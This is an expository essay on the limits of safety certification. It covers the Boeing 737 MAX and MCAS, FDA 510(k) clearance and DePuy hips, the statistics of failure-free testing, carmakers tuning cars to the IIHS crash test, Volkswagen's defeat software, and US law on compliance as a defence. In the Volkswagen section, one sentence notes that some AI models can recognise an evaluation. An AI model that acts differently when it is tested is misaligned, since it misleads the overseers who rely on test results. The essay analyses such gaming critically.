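The safety calculation relied on another generous assumption. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, for which the limit is about once in 10 million flight hours. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its operating range at the time. The system itself could then fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard practice. Multiplying by this figure is valid only if the failure is harmless in the rest of the range, but a false sensor reading could activate MCAS during an ordinary climb.

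### Why the FAA did not catch it

The angle-of-attack sensor fell outside the review because the Changed Product Rule covers changes and the areas they affect. Boeing had not changed the sensor from the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect it. But MCAS had made the sensor far more important, because a fault that once gave pilots misleading information could now cause MCAS to move the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended extending the rule to areas "affecting a change", which would have included the sensor.

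The FAA also knew too little about MCAS. Boeing presented it as a modification of an existing system that adjusted the stabiliser, and separate groups of officials each received only fragments of the information. Boeing and the FAA wrote 88 papers on certification issues for the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two of the relevant safety analyses, then delegated it to the Boeing employees who act on its behalf. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the officials who set training requirements did not fully understand the system either.

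Even the type certificate's data sheet could mislead a careful reader. It listed a modern rule on designing cockpits for the people who use them, with no exceptions noted, but Boeing had applied the rule to only part of the aircraft and nobody had assessed MCAS against it.

### The two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A workshop had miscalibrated one of the plane's sensors during a repair, so MCAS acted as if the nose were too high and pushed it down. Each time the pilots corrected the stabiliser with their electric switch and let go, MCAS reset, then pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

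Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. Neither that order nor Boeing's bulletin to pilots named MCAS. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a correction, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

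Between the crashes, the FAA office that oversees Boeing reviewed its own certification of MCAS. Its draft report, dated 8 February 2019, found no breach of FAA regulations. An FAA employee printed the draft the day after the second crash, and the agency never finished it.

The aircraft returned to service after Boeing corrected the software, among other changes. According to the FAA (2020), MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and stops while the pilots can still raise the nose. The corrections did not require a new kind of aircraft, and two of them resemble features of the tanker's version of MCAS.

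### What the reviewers concluded

The international panel behind the 2019 review included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes. But the process had not adequately addressed the cumulative effect of many changes, how systems work together, or how people respond to them. Boeing had submitted its evidence change by change, and some of its engineers described their job as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that regulations are less likely to cover every scenario as systems become more complex, so complying with all of them "does not necessarily ensure safety".

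In September 2020, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further, arguing that when a "compliant airplane" crashes twice in five months, the regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed. The committee's senior Republicans, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, replied that no expert review had found the system "fundamentally broken or in need of wholesale reform", as Rappler reported. Sam Graves complained that the investigation had started from its conclusion and "worked backwards from there", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

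The Republicans could cite a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department. The committee had asked experts across the industry whether a new type certificate would have produced a safer MAX, and they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have brought in newer rules, such as those on crew alerts. The interviews are weak evidence of what would have happened, since they record opinions about a review that nobody carried out. But a new certificate would not by itself have corrected the four-second assumption, which was in the FAA's current guidance.

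Both parties accepted that the FAA had followed its process. The two Republicans said so in July 2020 in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), adding that the FAA and Boeing must re-evaluate their assumptions. The phrase "compliant airplane" overstates how certain it is that the aircraft met every regulation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found it difficult to tell from Boeing's scattered documents whether the company had fully demonstrated compliance, and asked the FAA to re-examine three regulations, including the one on stalls. The stronger criticism of the system is that officials could review MCAS after 189 deaths and find no rule that Boeing had broken.

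### The 2020 law and its progress

*In the Wake of the Boeing 737 MAX Tragedies, T&I Leaders Applaud* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) records that leaders of both parties welcomed the House's passage of a reform bill in November 2020, despite the dispute. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law that December. It required the FAA to revise its practice on amended certificates and to consider whether to stop allowing amendments to certificates past a certain age.

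FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), the report of a group of six aviation authorities, agreed with the research organisation MITRE that there should be no fixed limit on a design's age. MITRE preferred to identify the standards that matter most for safety and restrict negotiation over those. That seems better, because an old design is not dangerous in every respect and a recent one can have a badly outdated part. Most of the authorities also wanted to abolish the exception for "impractical" requirements, which Boeing had used for crew alerts.

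A 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had modern crew alerting. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them that month on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

Work on updating the Changed Product Rule has been slow. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to finish by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 an advisory committee was still sending the agency definitions and draft wording. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) makes 28 recommendations, including a method for checking repeatedly whether a manufacturer has found every area that a change affects. It also calls for a way to notify the public of "impractical" exceptions and let people comment.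 The committee simplified one of its earlier definitions after foreign regulators warned that it could alter, and perhaps lower, the number of changes that count as significant. Changes classed as not significant can generally stay under the older rules.

In June 2026, the Department of Transportation published an FAA proposal to reduce the cost and time of certifying new and changed airliners. The FAA expects safety to stay the same or improve.

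### Substantial equivalence

The FDA's 510(k) shortcut for medical devices is looser in that it mainly compares a new device with an earlier product, called its predicate, while an amended aircraft still has to meet written safety requirements, even if some are old. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the maker must also show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

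The predicate may be a competitor's product, and it may have reached the market by the same route. The earliest predicates were on sale before the 1976 amendments, and most of them had never had a systematic safety review. A device recalled by its maker can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA removed it from the market or a court ruled against it.

A long chain of such comparisons can hide a gradual decline. Suppose each new version of a device has a failure rate 5 percent higher than the last, an increase too small for reviewers to detect. Every version looks equivalent to its predecessor, but after ten steps the failure rate is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original. Versions can also improve, and designers usually intend them to, but nobody has to compare the latest version directly with the first or test either of them in patients.

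### Metal-on-metal hips

An artificial hip has a ball, attached to a stem in the thigh bone, and a cup in the pelvis, usually lined with plastic. Surgeons in the 1960s also used hips with a metal ball in a metal cup, but largely abandoned them because too many came loose. Manufacturers later revived the idea with better alloys, hoping to avoid the wear seen in plastic linings.

In 2005 the FDA cleared one of these implants, the ASR XL, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. DePuy had not tested it in a clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates through FDA records and found a family tree of 95 devices going back more than five decades, including early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using. Different branches supplied precedents for different parts of the implant, but those precedents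 were not evidence of how the parts would wear against each other in a patient.

The shallow cup of DePuy's ASR XL hip implant could rub at its edge and shed particles of cobalt and chromium, which damaged the surrounding tissue in some patients. DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related version in August 2010, after surgeons had used about 93,000 of them worldwide. In British registry data, about 13 percent of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, several times the usual rate.

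A related version of DePuy's ASR XL hip implant used the same cup but capped the top of the patient's thigh bone instead of replacing it. In the United States, this version needed premarket approval. The FDA reviewed DePuy's clinical data and declined to approve it in 2009. By then the ASR XL, which had not needed premarket approval, had been on sale for four years. The FDA did not begin requiring that approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

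### The Institute of Medicine's advice

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, to examine the 510(k) route. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that the route generally does not evaluate safety and effectiveness, and cannot be made to do so as long as the test is similarity to an earlier device. It recommended that the FDA design a replacement instead of trying to repair the process. The committee found too little information to judge the devices already on the market as a group, and said it was not calling them unsafe.

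Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the process should not be eliminated, though the agency was open to improving it. Congress kept the process. The FDA's position has some merit, since most cleared devices are modest revisions of familiar products, and requiring clinical trials for all of them would delay useful improvements. This justifies the process as a way to ration the FDA's attention, but it does not answer the committee's point that a comparison with an older device is only as informative as the evidence about that device.

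The FDA has since tried to influence which predicates makers choose. In 2018 it reported that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and considered publishing a list of those clearances. Draft guidance in 2023 encouraged makers to prefer predicates without unresolved safety problems, but such guidance is not binding.

### What recall studies found

Researchers have counted recalls to try to find out whether cleared devices are more dangerous in practice. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA put in its most serious class, for defects that could cause serious injury or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71 percent) had come through the 510(k) route and 21 (19 percent) through premarket approval.

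Far more devices are cleared than approved, so these percentages do not show that clearance is riskier. The FDA was clearing roughly 3,000 devices a year, or 15,000 over the five years, so there was about one serious recall for every 190 clearances. It granted only a few dozen original premarket approvals a year, so the 21 recalls of approved devices were a much larger proportion of approvals.

Dubin and colleagues (2021) allowed for this by starting with all the devices, about 28,000 that the FDA cleared and 310 that it approved between 2008 and 2017, and checking which ones companies later recalled. Companies recalled about 11 percent of the cleared devices and 27 percent of the approved ones. Approved devices were about 2.7 times as likely to be recalled, after adjusting for time on the market.

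It would be just as wrong to conclude that premarket approval makes devices less safe, because that route is mainly for the riskiest devices, which doctors and regulators watch closely. A fault that leads to a recall in an implanted defibrillator might go unreported in a simpler device. Neither study can show how often the same device would have failed if the FDA had reviewed it by the other route, which a regulator needs to know to choose between the two routes.

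Comparisons within the 510(k) route avoid part of this problem. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had a recall in the most serious class were about six times as likely to have such a recall as similar devices with other predicates. This is consistent with defects passing from predicates to later devices, but it may also reflect that some kinds of device are hazardous, and their predicates usually are too.

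Nearly all medical devices that use AI were also cleared through the 510(k) route. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of recently cleared AI devices and found that more than a third descended from a device without AI. In such cases the older device's record is little help in predicting how often a trained model will misread a scan.

In a 2025 study, Lee and colleagues examined 950 of these devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial. In another 2025 study, Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices authorised by the end of 2023 and found that companies had recalled 40. Fewer than 2 percent of the devices' public summaries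 reported a randomised trial, and about 95 percent omitted the demographics of the patients whose data the maker had used.

Both studies found that about 6 percent of AI devices had been recalled, compared with the 11 percent that Dubin and colleagues found for cleared devices in general. The comparison means little, because many of the AI devices had been on the market for only a year or two. A recall also requires somebody to notice a fault and report it. Patients with a failing hip implant are in pain and go back to the surgeon, whereas a radiologist who relies on software that misses a small tumour may never learn of the mistake. Each recall also counts once, whether it corrects a label or withdraws an implant, and regardless of how many patients used the device.

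## How much a passed test can show

Before a product goes on sale, the main evidence of its safety is usually that it passed its tests. But a test of practical length cannot rule out rare failures, and makers usually know what the test is and can design the product to pass it.

### The arithmetic of a test without failures

Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), which shrinks as the test gets longer. A tester who has seen no failures can therefore reject high failure rates, because a machine that bad would probably have failed by now. At 95 percent confidence, the tester rejects any rate that would have given the machine less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run. In general, for confidence c, the test must be long enough that the chance of a clean run at rate r is only 1 − c:

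e^(−rt) = 1 − c

t = −ln(1 − c) / r

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than r times per hour, a test has to run without a failure for about 3/r hours, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Statisticians use the same result in reverse as the "rule of three", under which the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when keyhole surgery was spreading and some teams were claiming no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 3 percent, and a 3 percent rate would be alarming for a routine procedure.

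The 95 percent means that a machine exactly at the limit would fail the test 19 times out of 20. It is easy to misread as the chance that a machine that passed is within the limit, but that chance also depends on how likely the machine was to be within the limit before the test.

### A billion hours and 275 million miles

The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner is about one per billion flight hours. To support that rate at 95 percent confidence, a test would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying nonstop would need more than 340,000 years to complete the test, and a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years.

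In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

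This is a minimum, because it assumes perfect performance. A company would need far more test driving to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same hundred cars. A smaller difference would take even longer to detect.

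The method works much better for common failures. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and the same fleet could show that it matched that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months. Test driving before a car goes on sale can therefore reveal a good deal about ordinary crashes but almost nothing about deaths. Waymo's driverless cars passed 100 million miles in 2025, but largely by carrying the public. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale, and recommended pilot programmes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

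### Software that nobody can test for long enough

In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that testing could not establish the reliability that aviation demands of its most critical software. Software can have a failure rate because the inputs that trigger a coding mistake arrive unpredictably. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester running one copy of such a system would wait on average more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

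Butler and Finelli of NASA then examined ways engineers hoped to avoid such a long test. One was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But by then the bugs would be so rare that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

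Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times the expected wait. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are hard to find and fixing them improves the program little. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and ruling that out by testing requires running the program for a long time again.

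Running tests faster than real time helps if the system is usually idle. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day could be tested on enough inputs in about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so it has hardly any idle time to skip.

The most promising idea was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. However, programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were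 independent.

Better-separated teams might do better, but nobody could confirm it by testing. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. An engineer could test them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that they fail independently. The engineer's estimate of the system's failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

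The software may still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products have been extremely reliable. They cite American telephone exchanges, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew this from the record of many exchanges in daily use. Littlewood and Strigini object to claiming such reliability before there is a record. *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

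Testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. By the rule of three, a tester could support that figure with about 30,000 failure-free demands, a large but feasible test. The plant then needs separate protection for when the software fails. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. A team that only follows its standard may then skip a measurement that would have revealed a way to reduce risk.

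### What earlier evidence can add

One objection to these very long test times is that engineers already know something about a product before they test it, such as how its predecessors performed, who built it and how it was built. Bayesian statistics lets them state this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before the test, and then update it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini themselves favour this approach and calculated its limits. An observer with no relevant prior knowledge who sees the software run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. In general, the chance of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). In the simplest version of their formula, earlier evidence counts as extra hours without failure. Suppose a buyer wants an even chance that the software will run for a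 million hours but can test it for only 1,000. The earlier evidence must then be equivalent to the other 999,000 hours, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the evidence the buyer needs.

There is a good argument for using earlier evidence anyway. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an article on estimating the chance of events that have not happened yet, advises statisticians to be "candid" rather than "conservative". A cautious upper limit can lead to a bad decision when somebody uses it as an estimate. For example, a hospital that has done a new operation 100 times without a death might record its death rate as 3 percent, the upper limit under the rule of three. It might then go back to an older operation that kills 1 percent of patients, even if everything surgeons know about the new one suggests that it is safer.

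The reply assumes that the earlier evidence is strong and that it applies to the new product. Both assumptions are hard to defend when the target is one failure in a billion hours. If a company's development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes someone has established that all ten earlier products reached the target.

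Whether the evidence applies is a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, or how much confidence in one should carry over to the other. A small change to a system can also alter how much the old record shows. The angle-of-attack sensors on earlier Boeing 737s had flown for millions of hours, but those aircraft did not have MCAS, so a false reading could not trigger it.

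A designer can make the assumptions easier to defend by structuring the system so that the reliability calculation becomes simple arithmetic, as *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes. For example, a complicated main program might have a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the main program fails once in 10,000 demands, and assessors put the chance that the backup contains any fault at 1 in 1,000, they can multiply the two and claim a failure rate of about one in 10 million. Testing can support the first figure, while the second is still a judgement about a program small enough for people to examine line by line and perhaps prove correct.

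### Crash tests on one side of the car

The arithmetic so far depends on the test being a fair sample of ordinary use. That is harder to believe once makers know the test and have a reason to do well on it. A single crash test, for example, has to represent thousands of different crashes. If a car does well in a crash its engineers had not specially prepared for, it probably has a strong body and good airbags, which would help in other crashes too. But engineers who know exactly where the barrier will strike can get the same result by strengthening only that part of the car.

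The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, came across this in its own ratings. No law requires a car to pass its tests, but makers compete for its awards. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. An impact so near the corner bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. Within four years, 13 makers had responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating of "good".

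IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports crash tests of seven small SUVs from the 2014 to 2016 model years, all rated good on the driver's side. Engineers moved the barrier to the passenger's side, where only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have been rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. On the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

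Seven vehicles, crashed once each, are too few to estimate how common the problem was. Some of the difference between sides was also to be expected, because the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car. IIHS thought the small gaps for the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between tests. The gaps of 10 inches for the Rogue and 13 inches for the RAV4 need another explanation, and these were the only two vehicles whose structure visibly differed from one side to the other. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also crumpled substantially more on the passenger's side, so removing the bumper would not have revealed the weakness to a buyer.

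A second comparison shows the test's influence more clearly. The engineers also crashed a CR-V and a RAV4 on the passenger's side in an older test, which uses 40 percent of the car's width. Both cars did about as well as they had on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on the opposite side of the car, so a maker selling worldwide had to protect both sides, whereas only IIHS ran the newer test. IIHS did not accuse the makers of bad faith, and its chief research officer, David Zuby, acknowledged that he had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that was quicker.

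To remedy this, IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017 and required at least an acceptable result for its top award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports the first results. One other car was rated acceptable and two marginal, mainly because the dummy's head slid off the airbag. No car's structure was rated marginal or poor. These were different models from the SUVs, so the two sets of results do not measure how much any one car improved, but IIHS's engineers thought some makers had begun preparing as soon as they read the 2016 study. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by March 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

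It is harder to say how many people this has saved. IIHS found that drivers of vehicles rated good on the driver's side were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The benefit is probably larger in the kind of crash that the test imitates, but federal data do not identify those crashes. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that the driver-side test had saved about 3,600 lives by 2024 and the passenger-side test 185. Only 39 of those 185 people were wearing seat belts. A lower figure is natural for the passenger side because the test is newer and the seat is often empty. But the researchers are IIHS staff evaluating their own programme, and their estimates mostly do not adjust for differences such as the driver's age. The count of lives is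 much rougher than the crash results, which are good evidence that makers changed their cars.

A test also becomes less useful when nearly every product passes it. By 2012, about 90 percent of the vehicles IIHS rated had earned a good rating in its original side test. IIHS later introduced a harder version, and its *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reported that only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested earned a good rating. IIHS has since retired the original test. Replacing tests this way keeps manufacturers improving their cars, but buyers need to know which version a rating refers to, since a car rated good in the old test might be rated poor in the new one.

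### Software that recognised an emissions test

Volkswagen's diesels evaded an air pollution standard rather than a product safety standard, though nitrogen oxides do harm people's lungs. The case is still relevant because the test measured real emissions and the laboratory ran it properly, yet the result was worthless as evidence of what the cars emitted on the road.

The US laboratory emissions test ran the car on rollers through a fixed, published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these did not match the test, the car cut back its emission controls and emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Repeating the test would not have helped, because the software would have detected it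 each time and the car would have passed again.

Measurements under other conditions exposed the cars. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators withheld approval of its next diesel models.

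The US Environmental Protection Agency responded that month by announcing extra tests under conditions it would not disclose to carmakers in advance. The European Union already knew that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and had been preparing a road test before the scandal. From September 2017, new models had to pass this test with portable instruments on board, and from September 2019 all new cars had to. Roadside measurements later showed that diesels approved under the test emitted far less nitrogen oxide than earlier ones, although the laboratory limit had not changed.

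Even the road test limits temperature, speed and the kind of trip, and a maker can design for those limits. At first, it also allowed cars a little more than twice the laboratory limit. The EU therefore added checks on cars already in use, and since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself and order recalls. It is much harder for a maker to prepare for an inspector's check on a privately owned three-year-old car than for a laboratory test with a published schedule. The same reasoning applies to AI models, some of which can recognise an evaluation without being programmed to.

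### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose a product passes 300 test cases without a failure. If the cases are independent and drawn at random from ordinary use, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/300, or 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The product might never fail, or it might fail as often as once in 100 uses. If people use it 100,000 times a day, a 1 percent rate means 1,000 failures a day. A product that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass this test about three times out of four.

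The upper limit is higher if the cases are not independent. If the tester wrote 30 cases and made ten slight variations of each, and the product handles all ten variations of a case the same way, the test has only 30 independent cases. The upper limit then rises to nearly 10 percent.

Next, suppose the cases are independent but the mixture is wrong. The test had 270 easy cases and 30 hard ones, but half the cases in ordinary use are hard. A product that never fails on easy cases and fails on 9.5 percent of hard ones would still have a 5 percent chance of passing. In use it would fail almost 5 percent of the time, about five times the limit the tester reported. If the test left out a kind of case that makes up a fifth of real uses, the product could pass all 300 test cases and still fail on every case of that kind.

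A passed test can mislead, even when each test is fair, if the maker chooses which result to report. Suppose a maker has 20 versions of a product, all of which fail 1 percent of the time. Each has only about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 fresh cases, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 63 percent. If the maker submits that version and does not mention the other 19, the certificate will look the same as one for a product that passed on its first attempt. A maker who knows the 300 cases in advance can design a version to pass them without relying on chance.

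A larger test fixes only the first of these problems, the loose statistical limit. To fix the others, the tester has to know how people will use the product and keep some test cases secret, and the maker has to disclose every attempt. For safety-critical systems that use machine learning, the National Academies propose that public test sets divide the task into scenarios, state how severe the harm could be in each, and require acceptable risk across a range of possible mixtures of those scenarios. With results split by scenario, a buyer with mostly hard cases could see that only 30 of the 300 passes were relevant.

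## What compliance counts for in court

When a product injures someone, US courts generally treat its compliance with a safety standard as evidence that the maker took reasonable care, but a jury can still find that a careful maker would have done more. Breaking a standard usually weighs more heavily than meeting one. In most states, a company that violates a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law aims to prevent is negligent without further proof.

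The rule that complying with a safety standard does not rule out negligence is older than most product regulation. In 1892, in a case about a man killed at a railway crossing, the Supreme Court held that a railway might have to do more than give the warning signals a statute required. Legislators write for ordinary crossings, and the railway is more likely to know which of its crossings are unusually dangerous. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of case law many judges follow, restated the rule in 1965. Under its version, someone who complied can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken extra precautions, though a court may accept compliance as enough when the situation called for none.

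In 1969 a four-year-old girl in Minnesota reached across an electric stove and her cotton pyjamas caught fire. The cloth met the federal flammability standard, but its maker had known for years how easily it burned. In 1980 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the jury's award, including $1 million to punish the company. Compliance with the standard did not settle the case, so the jury could consider what the company knew.

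Congress can change the rule for a particular product because most injury suits rely on duties set by state law, and federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Some federal statutes expressly forbid states to add requirements. In other cases a court infers a conflict, either because a company could not obey both laws or because the state's rule would defeat the purpose of the federal one.

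### Cars and the saving clause

For cars, Congress wrote the general rule into the statute. Under section 30103(e) of title 49 of the U.S. Code (*Relationship to other laws*), compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Lawyers call this a saving clause because it preserves the right to sue. The House committee that worked on the original act in 1966 explained that compliance "is not to be a defense".

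A state's car standards must match the federal ones, but a jury can penalise a carmaker for omitting a feature that the state's legislature could not require. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief supporting the carmaker in *Geier v. American Honda*, a case about airbags, describes this as a compromise between uniform rules for makers and compensation for accident victims.

The airbag case tested how far the compromise went. Alexis Geier was seriously injured in January 1992 when the 1987 Honda Accord she was driving in Washington, DC, hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag. Her family argued that leaving out the airbag was a design defect. Honda had complied with the federal standard, which required at least 10 percent of a maker's 1987 cars to have some form of automatic protection. The maker could choose airbags, automatic seat belts or another device that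 met the performance requirements.

The transportation secretary had decided in 1984 not to require airbags in every car. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, she feared that people who distrusted airbags would disable them, that owners would not pay to replace them after a crash, and that they might injure unbelted children in small cars. She wanted a mix of devices on the road so that the public could get used to them and researchers could find out which worked better.

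In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four. The majority held that the saving clause preserves injury suits in general but does not protect a suit that conflicts with a federal rule. A verdict for Geier would have required an airbag in every similar car and defeated the plan for a mixture. The secretary's worry about children also proved correct. In this case the regulator had a safety reason for not demanding more, so the standard was not simply a minimum.

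Carmakers then argued that any federal standard offering a choice of equipment had the same effect. *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) ended most of those arguments. Thanh Williamson was wearing only a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan when she died in a head-on collision. Federal rules let makers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat. The Supreme Court allowed her family's suit without dissent, because the regulator had left the choice open mainly because of cost and did not particularly want both kinds of belt in use. Nearly every standard reflects a judgement about cost. If that were enough to block a suit, almost every minimum standard would also be a maximum, and the saving clause would have little effect.

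A carmaker relying on *Geier* now has to show that the regulator wanted carmakers to have a choice because that choice served an important federal aim, which few can do. In 2022 the Arizona Supreme Court let a family sue over a 2014 Jeep without automatic emergency braking, although no federal standard required the feature. A carmaker that leaves it out in 2028, a year before the federal deadline, could face the same claim.

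### Cleared devices and approved devices

The medical device statute has a preemption clause that applies to injury suits as well as state regulations. No state may impose a requirement on a device's safety that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for that device. Whether a patient can sue therefore depends on whether the FDA's decision to let the device on the market counts as a federal requirement.

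The U.S. Supreme Court case *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a Medtronic pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. Medtronic notified the FDA of the lead in October 1982, and the agency cleared it by the end of November as substantially equivalent to older devices. The FDA told the company not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of the lead's safety. Lora Lohr, the plaintiff, received a pacemaker with the lead in 1987. The lead failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery.

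The Court let her sue because the FDA had found only that the lead resembled devices sold before 1976, and had not required any particular design. A jury that found the design unsafe would not contradict anything the agency had decided.

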